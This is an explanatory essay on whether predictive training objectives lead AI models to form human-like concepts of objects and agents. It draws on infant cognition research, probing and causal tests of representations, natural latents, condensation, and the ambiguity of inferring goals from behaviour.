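# Do predictive training objectives converge on a human-like ontology of objects and agents?

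## What is being asked, and why does alignment depend on it?

An ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a mind or a model uses to represent the world. People rely on one whenever they give an instruction. Someone who says "keep the child away from the stove" assumes that the stove stays put and stays hot while nobody is looking at it. They also assume that the child is the same person in the hall as in the kitchen, and wants things and moves towards them, and that the goal is to keep the child from getting burnt. A helper who lacks these assumptions has little basis for interpreting the instruction, while one who shares them will turn the pan handles inwards without being asked.

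Many current AI systems start with a quite different kind of training. Engineers give a network text or video with something missing and adjust the network until it guesses the missing part well, without telling it about stoves or children. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, don't yet know whether such a network comes to divide the world roughly as people do or in other ways that work equally well for guessing. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over the closely related question of which concepts a baby must have from the start and which it can learn by watching.

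Mismatched concepts can ruin an attempt to learn what somebody wants. If a pedestrian stands in a bicycle lane, an observer who assumes that she knows what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) quantify this kind of mistake in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual technique for inferring goals from behaviour, finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available, assuming that the person knows how actions lead to outcomes. If the person plans with a simplified picture of those effects, the resulting loss can reach γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the true picture and the simplified one, where R is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each further step into the future. The factor is 90R at γ = 0.9 and 9,900R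 at γ = 0.99.

They also simulated a walker in a small maze who did not realise that some blocks had walkable gaps, and so went to the less attractive goal two times out of three. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred that goal. A version that inferred concepts and rewards together identified the walker's preference correctly. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values.

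In the maze, the researchers could write both ways of seeing the blocks into the program by hand, but a network trained on raw video has no such hand-written descriptions. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a system's own representation corresponds to the things a human-stated goal is about. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, adds that the representation may change in ways its developers did not foresee, which makes the problem harder. The tutorial points out that even the goal "make diamonds" raises this problem, because there is no general rule for getting from a program that predicts a webcam's output to the number of diamonds in the room.

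### Predictive objectives

A predictive objective is a training goal that rewards a model only for guessing missing or future data. It comes in three main forms.

A language model predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Over billions of predictions, training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two small language models through training. They found that information such as a word's part of speech generally became easier to read from the networks' activity as training went on, even though the penalty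 has no term for parts of speech.

Masked-pixel models, such as the VideoMAE family, learn by filling in blanked-out parts of video clips. The penalty is the difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones, so a wrongly guessed patch of fluttering leaves can increase the penalty as much as a wrongly placed ball.

Latent prediction replaces the pixels with a learned summary of them. The main example is V-JEPA, a video model from Meta described in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses the numbers for the visible part of a clip to predict those for the hidden part. Training penalizes the distance between this prediction and the encoder's output for the whole clip. Because the encoder learns too, it can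 drop unpredictable details, including the leaves. Garrido and colleagues place this design midway between pixel prediction and "structured" models, in which programmers code objects and three-dimensional space by hand.

None of these penalties contains a term for an object, a person or a goal. Models that make the same predictions get the same score, however they represent the world internally. If such a model has a category like "stove", the category either helped it predict or is a by-product of something that did. The theory of natural latents, on which the world favours some summaries over others, gives one reason to expect such categories. Companies also train their chat assistants further, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so an assistant's categories may come partly from those later stages.

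### Objects and agents

Developmental psychology supplies working definitions of objects and agents. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), a summary of some forty years of infant research, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke identifies cohesion, continuity and solidity as the properties that govern how objects move. An object is thus a bounded body that holds together as it moves, travels along an unbroken path, and does not pass through other bodies. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, also list contact: objects affect one another's motion when, and only when, they touch. Cups and stoves are objects in this sense, but heaps of sand and shadows are not.

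An agent uses what it perceives to pursue goals, and this takes effort. According to Spelke, infants treat actions as intentional, goal-directed, perceptually guided, efficient and causal. An efficient agent avoids unnecessary effort, so people expect someone who wants a biscuit to take the short way to it. If she takes a longer route for one biscuit but not for another, they infer that she likes the first one better. Agents are also exempt from the contact rule, since a parent can call back a child from across a room but not a rolling ball.

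A child fits both definitions, because she is a solid body that cannot pass through a closed safety gate and an agent that will look for a way to open it. Harm and heat fit neither, so a model with perfect concepts of object and agent would still lack part of what it needs to follow the kitchen instruction.

These definitions describe how people divide the world into objects and agents, which need not match the divisions used in physics. Kinzler and Spelke note that the principles of cohesion, continuity and contact fail at the smallest and largest scales that science can study. A model could therefore represent the world accurately without dividing it up as people do.

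### What "innate" can mean

Core knowledge is the hypothesis that infants start with a few innate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Spelke now counts at least six. The dispute over this hypothesis bears directly on predictive models, but "innate structure" can mean several different things, because it covers whatever a learner has before experience.

Innate structure can mean the contents of the mind, meaning the concepts themselves. A newborn who already expects solid things to block one another has innate content. It can also mean machinery, which is the architecture of the brain or network and the rule by which it learns. Or it can mean readouts, which are fixed ways of using what the learner acquires, such as a tendency to stare at whatever defies expectation, whether or not the expectation was learned. *Ontology identification* gives a more consequential human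 example of a readout, in which people evolved a standard way of representing other people, together with desires that attach to that representation, such as not wanting to be embarrassed in front of them.

V-JEPA has no innate contents, but it has a good deal of machinery, all chosen by engineers, who decided what to hide from the model and had it predict summaries instead of pixels. Garrido and colleagues write that their results challenge the need for hard-wired core knowledge. The results do challenge the need for innate contents, but they don't bear on the case for special machinery or on whether the model would care about anything it represents.

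An ability that appears early may still be learned, since even a three-month-old has had three months of visual experience. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) call infants' grasp of physics and of other minds "start-up software", and they deliberately use the term whether the ability is learned or innate. To tell which it is, researchers need to study newborns, or animals whose entire visual experience they control.

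### Surprise as a measurement

Infants and video predictors cannot report what they expect, so researchers test both with the violation-of-expectation method. They compare the response to a possible event with the response to a closely matched impossible one.

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the classic experiment, from 1985. Jean Piaget had observed that infants younger than eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues suspected that searching was too hard for them, so they measured looking instead. They showed infants of five and a half months a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest.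 Then they put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. The difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path.

Paulus (2022) argues that the method behind such findings rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant research should abandon it. Much of the worry concerns small samples and the possibility that infants respond to some visual feature of the scene. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events,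 a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Their response to sights that were merely new was about as large (0.24), but only the response to new sights was stronger in studies that fully habituated the infants beforehand, which makes it hard to reduce one response to the other. One of two tests for publication bias suggested that the true effect of unexpected events is somewhat smaller. The effect looks real, but any single study of two dozen babies is weak evidence, and infants may have learned the expectations that these studies detect.

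For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido and colleagues give the model the opening frames of a clip and let it predict the rest. They compute a score S = d(p(c), t), where c is the encoded opening, p(c) is the prediction from it, t is the encoding of what actually followed, and d is a distance. They count the model as correct on a pair of clips when the impossible one gets the higher score. The experimenters themselves chose to interpret this error as surprise, and for each physical property they also picked the length of opening that gave the best result.

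Prediction error can be high for reasons unrelated to physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) animated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting made it either stop at platform height or keep falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the opening. V-JEPA 2, a later version of the model, had higher average error in both settings when the ball stopped. Its error was therefore higher for the impossible event over the opening, as it would be if the model understood gravity, but lower for the impossible event at the platform, where the ball passed through solid matter. When Hristov and colleagues used an error threshold fixed in advance to detect violations, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. Error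 supports a claim about a concept only if the experimenters have ruled out that the impossible event is just harder to predict, as the familiar 180-degree swing allowed them to do with the infants.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activity at one layer inside a network, which researchers train to recover some label and then test on new examples. Hristov and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2 that identified which of four appearances a clip had about 98% of the time. Their probes distinguished possible events from impossible ones about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

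A high score is evidence that the information is present in an accessible form, but it may also reflect the probe's own learning. For example, a probe for place names can memorise that "Paris" is one. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its score from the first probe's. A low score is weaker evidence of absence than it appears, because a more flexible probe sometimes recovers structure that a linear one misses, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

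The larger gap is between what a probe can read from a network's activity and what the network does with it. Activity can contain information that no later step of the computation uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a language model's activity into many features and compared those that mattered to a probe with those that mattered to the model's output. Deleting features that mattered to both changed the output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe.

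### Three grades of sharing a concept

A model can share a concept with people to different degrees. The concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the model. It is used if the model's predictions depend on it. It has the same boundaries if it covers the same cases as the human concept, including unfamiliar ones. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into information, usable information and information in actual use. For example, a rat's brain may hold detailed, easily decoded information about the texture of a maze's walls that plays no part in finding the cheese.

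Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image classifier to count black squares and bars on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no errors. (The same tests apply to predictors.) In its last layers, a probe could decode the total from a single patch containing a shape, with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the classifier used this information, they copied the activity of such a patch from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different total, and the answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying one shape's activity from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two.

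Neither test shows whether the network's "two" means the same as a person's. The test images had the same format as the training images, with every shape filling whole squares of the grid, so a perfect score doesn't show how the network would count overlapping squares, or a bar that passes behind another and is visible at both ends. People count the partly hidden bar once, but a network that had learned to count separate black regions would count it twice. Such a network would still have given the same answers as a person on every training image in which no two shapes touched.

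It can be hard to say whether such an answer is a mistake about the human concept or a correct application of a different one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) allows for the first reading, because its conditions for saying that part of a network represents something include the possibility of misrepresentation, along with information and use. For someone giving instructions, the distinction matters less than whether the category covers the cases they mean. A household robot might have a decodable category for "child" and use it every day to guide its actions, yet that category might still exclude a child who crawls under the table in a dinosaur costume.

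## Why might prediction alone produce objects and agents, and why might it not?

One reason to expect a network trained only to predict to form categories for objects is that the parts of a solid thing move together. Suppose a mug covers 50 patches of a video frame, and someone is about to slide it in one of 16 equally likely directions. The direction has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A model that sees one patch move but treats every patch separately still has 49 × 4 = 196 bits of uncertainty about the rest. If it represents the patches as one thing with one motion, it has none. Grouping would reduce uncertainty much less for sand poured out of the mug, because the grains move more independently. The reduction is largest for bodies that hold together, the property Spelke calls cohesion. Continuity also reduces uncertainty from one frame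 to the next, since a mug on an unbroken path must be near its previous position.

Another reason is that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away. The mug contains a huge number of atoms, but its position, speed and temperature are nearly all anyone needs to predict what it will do to the table or to the person drinking from it. The exact motion of each atom gets lost in noise before it can affect anything across the room. If a few numbers are enough for most predictions at a distance, very different learners have a reason to find the same ones.

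The alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this into the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) quotes a description of the hypothesis, which says that some low-dimensional summaries of the world are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on using them. In his own version, Wentworth also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. This second claim matters most for alignment, and it doesn't follow from the first, because learners could converge on summaries that people don't use.

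The same reasoning applies to agents. What a child does in the hall is connected to what she does in the kitchen an hour later mainly through a few lasting facts about her, such as her desire for a biscuit. A model that represents this desire can use the first scene to predict the second.

Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, prove a formal version of the argument for objects. They assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. In the simplest case, no pixel depends on two objects at once. In the next simplest, two objects can affect the same pixel, but only by adding their contributions. Under such conditions, a learner can recover variables that each belong to a single object. The theory also suggests penalizing an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, for the capacity of its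 compressed code and for interactions between concepts during reconstruction. An ordinary predictive objective has neither penalty, so in this theory objects come from prediction combined with well-chosen penalties.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner's latent variables are guaranteed to translate into another's. They start with two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, and define two conditions.

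Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ satisfies redundancy if either part, X₁ or X₂, is enough on its own to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once that part is known. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any one patch shows the colour.

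A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A thermometer in any chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one chunk gives practically no information about those in a distant one.

Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that Λ mediates, that a second variable Λ′ is redundant, and that knowing Λ still leaves two possible values for Λ′, say red and blue. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′ on their own, so given Λ there is some chance that X₁ indicates red and some chance that X₂ indicates blue. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, both could happen at once, and Λ′ would be both red and blue. This is impossible, so Λ must determine Λ′.

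Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between the two parts with their own latent variable. If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob has chosen. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same information.

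Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediator is known, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about the redundant variable after seeing just one part. The theorem then becomes

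H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large parts, instead of treating every roll as a part of its own.

### Two batches of coin flips

A numerical example uses a biased coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias (Λ) and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁), notes whether heads or tails came up more often (Λ′), and then flips it another 1,000 times (X₂).

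Given the bias, no flip gives any information about another, so ε_med = 0. The majority is nearly redundant. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. The majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possibilities. Carol's uncertainty there is up to one bit, so the average should be near 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias then determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

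This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, which halves the bound. The uncertainty about the majority given the bias, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

The theorem also covers learners with no concept of bias. Such a learner might just record the number of heads in the first batch. That count is also a mediator, because nothing else about the first batch helps to predict the second, and it reveals the majority. But the majority is not a natural latent. Knowing that most flips were heads leaves open whether the proportion was 51% or 99%, so each batch still provides a lot of information about the other. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because it makes the batches independent and either batch is usually enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

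### How much the theorem guarantees

The theorem's guarantee applies only to predictors that meet its conditions, and even then it is limited. Alice and Bob must agree on the probabilities of their observations, but a person and a video model don't agree on the probabilities of pixels, which no person could even state. Wentworth and Lorell weaken this requirement by letting X₁ and X₂ be only some of what the learners observe, so a person and a model might still agree about something coarser, such as where the mug will be.

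Suitable variables may also not exist. An exact natural latent over two observations requires a quantity that can be computed from either one alone and accounts for everything they have in common. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

"Function of" is a weak relation, too. When Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable, he may only be storing a copy of half the photograph. The bicycle's colour is a function of that copy, but Bob has no concept of colour. Critics of the hypothesis give encryption as a stronger example. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who can't unscramble it. A simple probe might fail on such a representation even though the theorem holds. The theorem therefore guarantees less than decodability in the sense of the previous section, and it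 provides no evidence that the model uses the concept.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to carry the natural latent and leave out the rest, because every other variable that mediates between the two parts contains at least as much information. This is plausible for networks with tight bottlenecks, but many large networks have room to carry much more than the minimum.

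Critics have also objected that the answer depends on how one divides the world into parts. Imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But if we describe the same pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint reveals the side, and the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replies that physics favours local parts, because neighbouring things influence one another directly and distant things don't. This reply works fairly well for video, where each patch shows one small region, and less well for text, where a single word can refer to things scattered across the world.

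Finally, the errors are averages over all cases. If two categories disagree only in one case in a thousand, chosen at random, the uncertainty about one given the other is at most 0.011 bits, less than a tenth of the bound in the coin example. A category for children could fit within such a bound even if it left out the occasional child in a dinosaur costume. So an approximate natural latent can be very good evidence that two learners share the core of a concept but poor evidence that they draw the same boundaries.

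### A ball behind a screen

Even if a concept would improve a model's predictions, the improvement may be too small to affect training much. Suppose a ball in a video has rolled behind a screen with a narrow gap, and each frame is divided into 1,000 patches. Over 100 frames, the model makes 100,000 patch predictions. If the ball's hidden position determines the contents of only 2 patches, seen through the gap in a single frame, it affects 0.002% of those predictions.

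Early in training, when the model predicts every patch about equally badly, the ball also accounts for about 0.002% of the total error, so learning almost anything else in the scene would reduce the error more. Suppose the model then learns the rest of the scene so well that its error on each of the other patches is a thousandth of its error on each ball patch. If the error on a ball patch is 1, the two ball patches add up to 2 and the other 99,998 patches add up to about 100, so the ball's share of the error has risen to 2/102, or about 2%.

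The absolute gain from tracking the ball stays the same throughout, but the remaining gains from learning other things shrink as a model masters everything that is easier or more common. The incentive to represent hidden objects therefore becomes relatively stronger, which gives some reason to expect object permanence late in training, or only in large models.

Noise can stop the process. If fluttering leaves keep the average error on the other patches at a tenth of the ball's, the ball's share of the total error never gets above 0.02%. Latent prediction might help, but an encoder that can ignore the leaves might also ignore the ball, because the ball matters so rarely that ignoring it adds very little error. We can't tell from the arithmetic which happens, so researchers have had to test it with experiments on hidden objects.

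### The same walk, with opposite goals

With agents there is a further problem, which does not shrink as predictions improve. A woman enters a hallway with a café, A, on the left, and walks to it. One explanation is that she is rational and wants to be at A. Another is that she wants to avoid A but is anti-rational, meaning that she reliably does whatever serves her goals worst. Or perhaps she wants nothing in particular and has a habit of turning left. Moving the café to the other side helps with only one of these alternatives:

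| Explanation | Café on the left | Café on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants A | Turns left | Turns right |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid A | Turns left | Turns right |
| Habit of turning left | Turns left | Turns left |

If she turns right in the second hallway, that rules out the simple habit. A table listing what she does in every setting could still fit her behaviour. But with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is locked or a queue has formed, the table would need 2²⁰ lines, which is over a million. A learner with limited memory would do better to represent a goal and work out the actions from it. Varied data therefore favours goals over tables of habits, but not "wants A" over "wants to avoid A", because the first two explanations predict the same actions in every possible setting.

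Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this in general terms. They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

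(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and the person with every desire reversed, and every tendency in planning reversed to match, behaves exactly as before. More generally, any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this sort of ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the shortest programs for the two pairs have nearly the same length.

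Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. A planner that ignores rewards and produces the behaviour anyway, paired with a reward of zero for everything, is very close to that minimum. A planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, is also very close. A realistic account has to be longer, because it describes separately what the person values and the biases that get in the way. Explaining the behaviour as habit therefore doesn't require the million-line table, since a short program can generate the table's entries.

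They acknowledge a weakness in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest description. Their conclusions hold for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Still, a language designed to favour the true explanation would just build in the missing assumption.

In practice, an assumption about people rules out the reversed explanation, for example the assumption that they usually do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They also note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. The infants' expectation of efficient action seems to be one. It is enough to explain a walk to a café, but not the behavior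 of a smoker who buys cigarettes every morning and says each evening that he wants to quit.

This ambiguity doesn't make a predictor less accurate. A model with an internal variable that tracks the café could predict the woman's walk perfectly, whether the variable stood for attraction or aversion. The theorem about natural latents doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since it treats variables that differ only in their labels as equivalent. But a robot built to give the woman what she wants must distinguish attraction from aversion to choose between holding the café door open and locking it.

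### Whether learners need similar goals

Harwood argues that the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns a wide variety of learners, can't be true of a very wide variety. On this view, two systems converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, computing constraints and goals, and in that case the convergence is due more to the systems than to the world.

Harwood illustrates the role of goals with a small game. A player moves a cursor around a board of 36 black or white squares and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One version awards points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A program of unlimited length could store a separate rule for each square, but a short one needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another version awards points for a white rim and a black four-by-four centre, so a short program needs "rim" and "centre"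 instead. Players of the two versions see the board in the same way and have the same limits on memory, but they end up with different concepts.

In a reply to the essay, a defender of the hypothesis argues that each environment has a limited set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow system uses only a few of them. A system with very general abilities would have to be able to use nearly all of them. It could in principle reason without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. The defender accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals did not converge. This keeps the hypothesis testable in principle, but small experiments are hard to interpret because a defender can always attribute a mismatch to the systems'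 lack of general ability.

In another reply, both players share the same board. The first player then has to anticipate the second to predict what will happen to the squares, which gives it a reason to learn "rim" and "centre" after all. This reply is more important for predictive models because so much of their data records what people do and make. Human categories shape what people do, build and write, so a model may have to learn those categories to predict its data, even if nothing else in nature makes them useful for prediction.

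Harwood's point about goals still matters because two video models trained to predict the same clips share an objective, while a person has many others, such as staying warm and being liked. Similarity between trained models is therefore not yet evidence that they are similar to people. The hypothesis is also more plausible for some human concepts than for others. A tree's trunk and branches continue to exist and move together regardless of how anyone feels about them, but "justice" and "harm" probably depend partly on human instincts and history, so a learner might have to study people closely to work out what those concepts include.

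### Condensation

A single natural latent has to be recoverable from every part of the data. This suits a temperature but not a scene with many objects, because each object is relevant in only a few places. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many latent variables at once. According to Kirchner's summary in *Elementary condensation* (2026), the theory's central claim is that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

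Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the text the clerk has to fetch. Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 50 pages of their own, and that both rely on the same 100 pages about differential equations. If each subject has a self-contained notebook, the clerk fetches 300 pages for a visitor who asks about both. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk fetches 200 pages for every visitor, including those with only one question. If differential equations have a separate notebook tagged with both subjects, the clerk fetches 150 pages for one question and 200 for both, which matches or beats the other arrangements in every case.

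Condensation sorts information so that typical questions require only small parts of it (Demski 2026, *Condensation and relevance*). Ordinary compression wouldn't produce this arrangement, because it minimizes only the total length and can leave the contents mixed together. In the probabilistic version of the theory, each notebook becomes a latent variable and each question becomes a quantity the learner wants to know. For repeated flips of one coin, the coin's bias goes into the notebook that the clerk always fetches, and the remaining details of each flip go into a separate notebook for that flip.

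Eisenstat proved that two sets of latent variables must approximately correspond to each other if both score close to the theoretical minimum. This result covers hierarchies of concepts, which a single natural latent does not. Demski points out that for some data, no arrangement comes close to that minimum. He adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook is hard to justify except by the results it leads to. The theory also differs from predictive training, which rewards correct answers with no explicit penalty for looking things up, so training isn't guaranteed to produce a well-organized set of notebooks.

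The theory is weakest for visual scenes, which video models learn from. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, suspects that the colours at different points of a scene don't allow the kind of condensation for which the strongest results hold. One variable might describe the approximate position and shape of a tree, and another the details of a branch. But seeing the branch also provides information about the tree, and an observer who can't see the branch may be unable to work out the tree's overall shape. This makes the two variables hard to separate cleanly unless the tree is far larger than the branch.

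Eisenstat suggests that learners in such cases may share something looser than a one-to-one match, and gives the example of a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Suppose one learner records the number at noon and three o'clock, while another records it at one and four. No record in one list has an exact counterpart in the other, but a few records from nearby times in one list are enough to estimate any record in the other fairly well. If predictive models relate to human concepts in this way, someone searching a model for "child" would find no single variable for it and would have to combine several with slightly different meanings.

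## Which object concepts need innate structure, and which come from experience?

The theories of natural latents and condensation describe what a learner would gain by dividing the world into objects, but not how much it must have from the start to do so. Infants and young animals can help answer this question because they do come to divide the world into objects, and because researchers can, at least with animals, control what they see as they develop. If an expectation is present before the relevant experience, that experience did not produce it, and the fact that people have it is no reason to think that a network trained on video will acquire it too. If it appears only after particular experience, there is a stronger case that prediction could produce it.

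The core knowledge account holds that infants have an innate concept of objects. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Kellman and Spelke proposed an early version, in which infants conceive of the world from the start as made of connected things that move separately and persist as they move. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey also defends innate representations of objects, but she is at least as interested in how children later build concepts that no core system contains, such as fractions.

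The rival account gives experience a larger role. Bremner, Slater and Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, accept that infants have some innate ability but think it is mainly perceptual. In their view, infants get better over the first six months at picking up the visual cues that one object has gone behind another, such as a screen's edge gradually covering the object. Young infants need several cues at once, and fewer as they get older. Knowledge that objects persist develops later from this skill. An infant who stares at an impossible event has noticed a break in what it was seeing, and need not have reasoned about what is possible.

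### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke's best-known experiment tests cohesion. They showed 16 infants of about four months a black rod that moved from side to side behind a block, so that only its two ends were visible. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap where the block had been. The infants looked much longer at the short rods, even though these were closer to what they had seen, and showed no renewed interest in the complete rod, as if they had been watching a complete rod all along. Another 16 infants first saw a display in which only the top piece moved, and they looked about equally at the two test displays, so infants do not simply prefer broken rods.

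Infants treated the rod's ends as connected only when the rod moved, even though the ends also matched in colour and lined up when it was still. Kellman and Spelke took this as evidence against the theory that infants just favour the simplest pattern, and suggested that infants might have an inborn conception of objects. But common motion was also the cue that most reduced a predictor's uncertainty in the sliding mug example, so a learner that began with no notion of objects might well come to rely on it first.

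By four months, babies have had a long time to learn from watching things move. When Slater and others gave newborns the same task in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. But the rod was only about 4 millimetres behind the block, and newborns see poorly, so they may not have noticed that the rod was behind the block. Slater, Johnson and colleagues therefore increased the distance to 15 centimetres and tested 16 babies with an average age of just over three days (*The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, 1994). These babies also looked longer at the complete rod. In related studies, one- and two-month-olds showed no preference either way.

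The newborns may have failed because their motion perception was immature, even if cohesion is innate. Slater and colleagues, who included Spelke, point to evidence that the brain's detectors for the direction of motion start working between one and two months of age. Before then, a baby may not see that the two ends of the rod move together. Bremner and colleagues add that newborns do perceive a single rod in simplified displays with stroboscopic motion, where the rod jumps between positions. A system for cohesion could therefore be present at birth but lack usable input, though the results fit equally well with two months of learning which things move together.

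### Hidden objects

The rotating screen tests continuity and solidity at once, because the screen's full swing is surprising only to an infant who expects the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. They used two identical screens and a one-way mirror to make the screen appear to swing through the box. Partway through the swing, a change of lighting switched the infants' view from the screen in front of the box to the one with nothing behind it. The box was out of sight for about ten seconds of each twelve-second cycle.

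The infants' preference for the impossible event held on all three pairs of trials. The 22 infants in the control group, whose box stood clear of the screen, had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) later reported the same preference for the impossible event at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only in infants who had lost interest quickly beforehand. Infants who saw the same movements without a box did not look longer at the full swing.

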